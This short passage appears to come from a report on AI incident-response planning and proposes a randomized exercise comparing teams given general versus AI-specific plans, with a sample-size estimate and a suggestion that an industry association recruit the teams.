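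Researchers could test AI-specific plans directly with an exercise like the insurer's. They would randomly give half the teams a general plan and the other half a plan with AI-specific steps, then compare the teams' decisions. If the AI-specific plan raised the share of correct decisions from 50% to 80%, a study would need about 39 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One insurer could not supply nearly that many, but an industry association could recruit them from its members.
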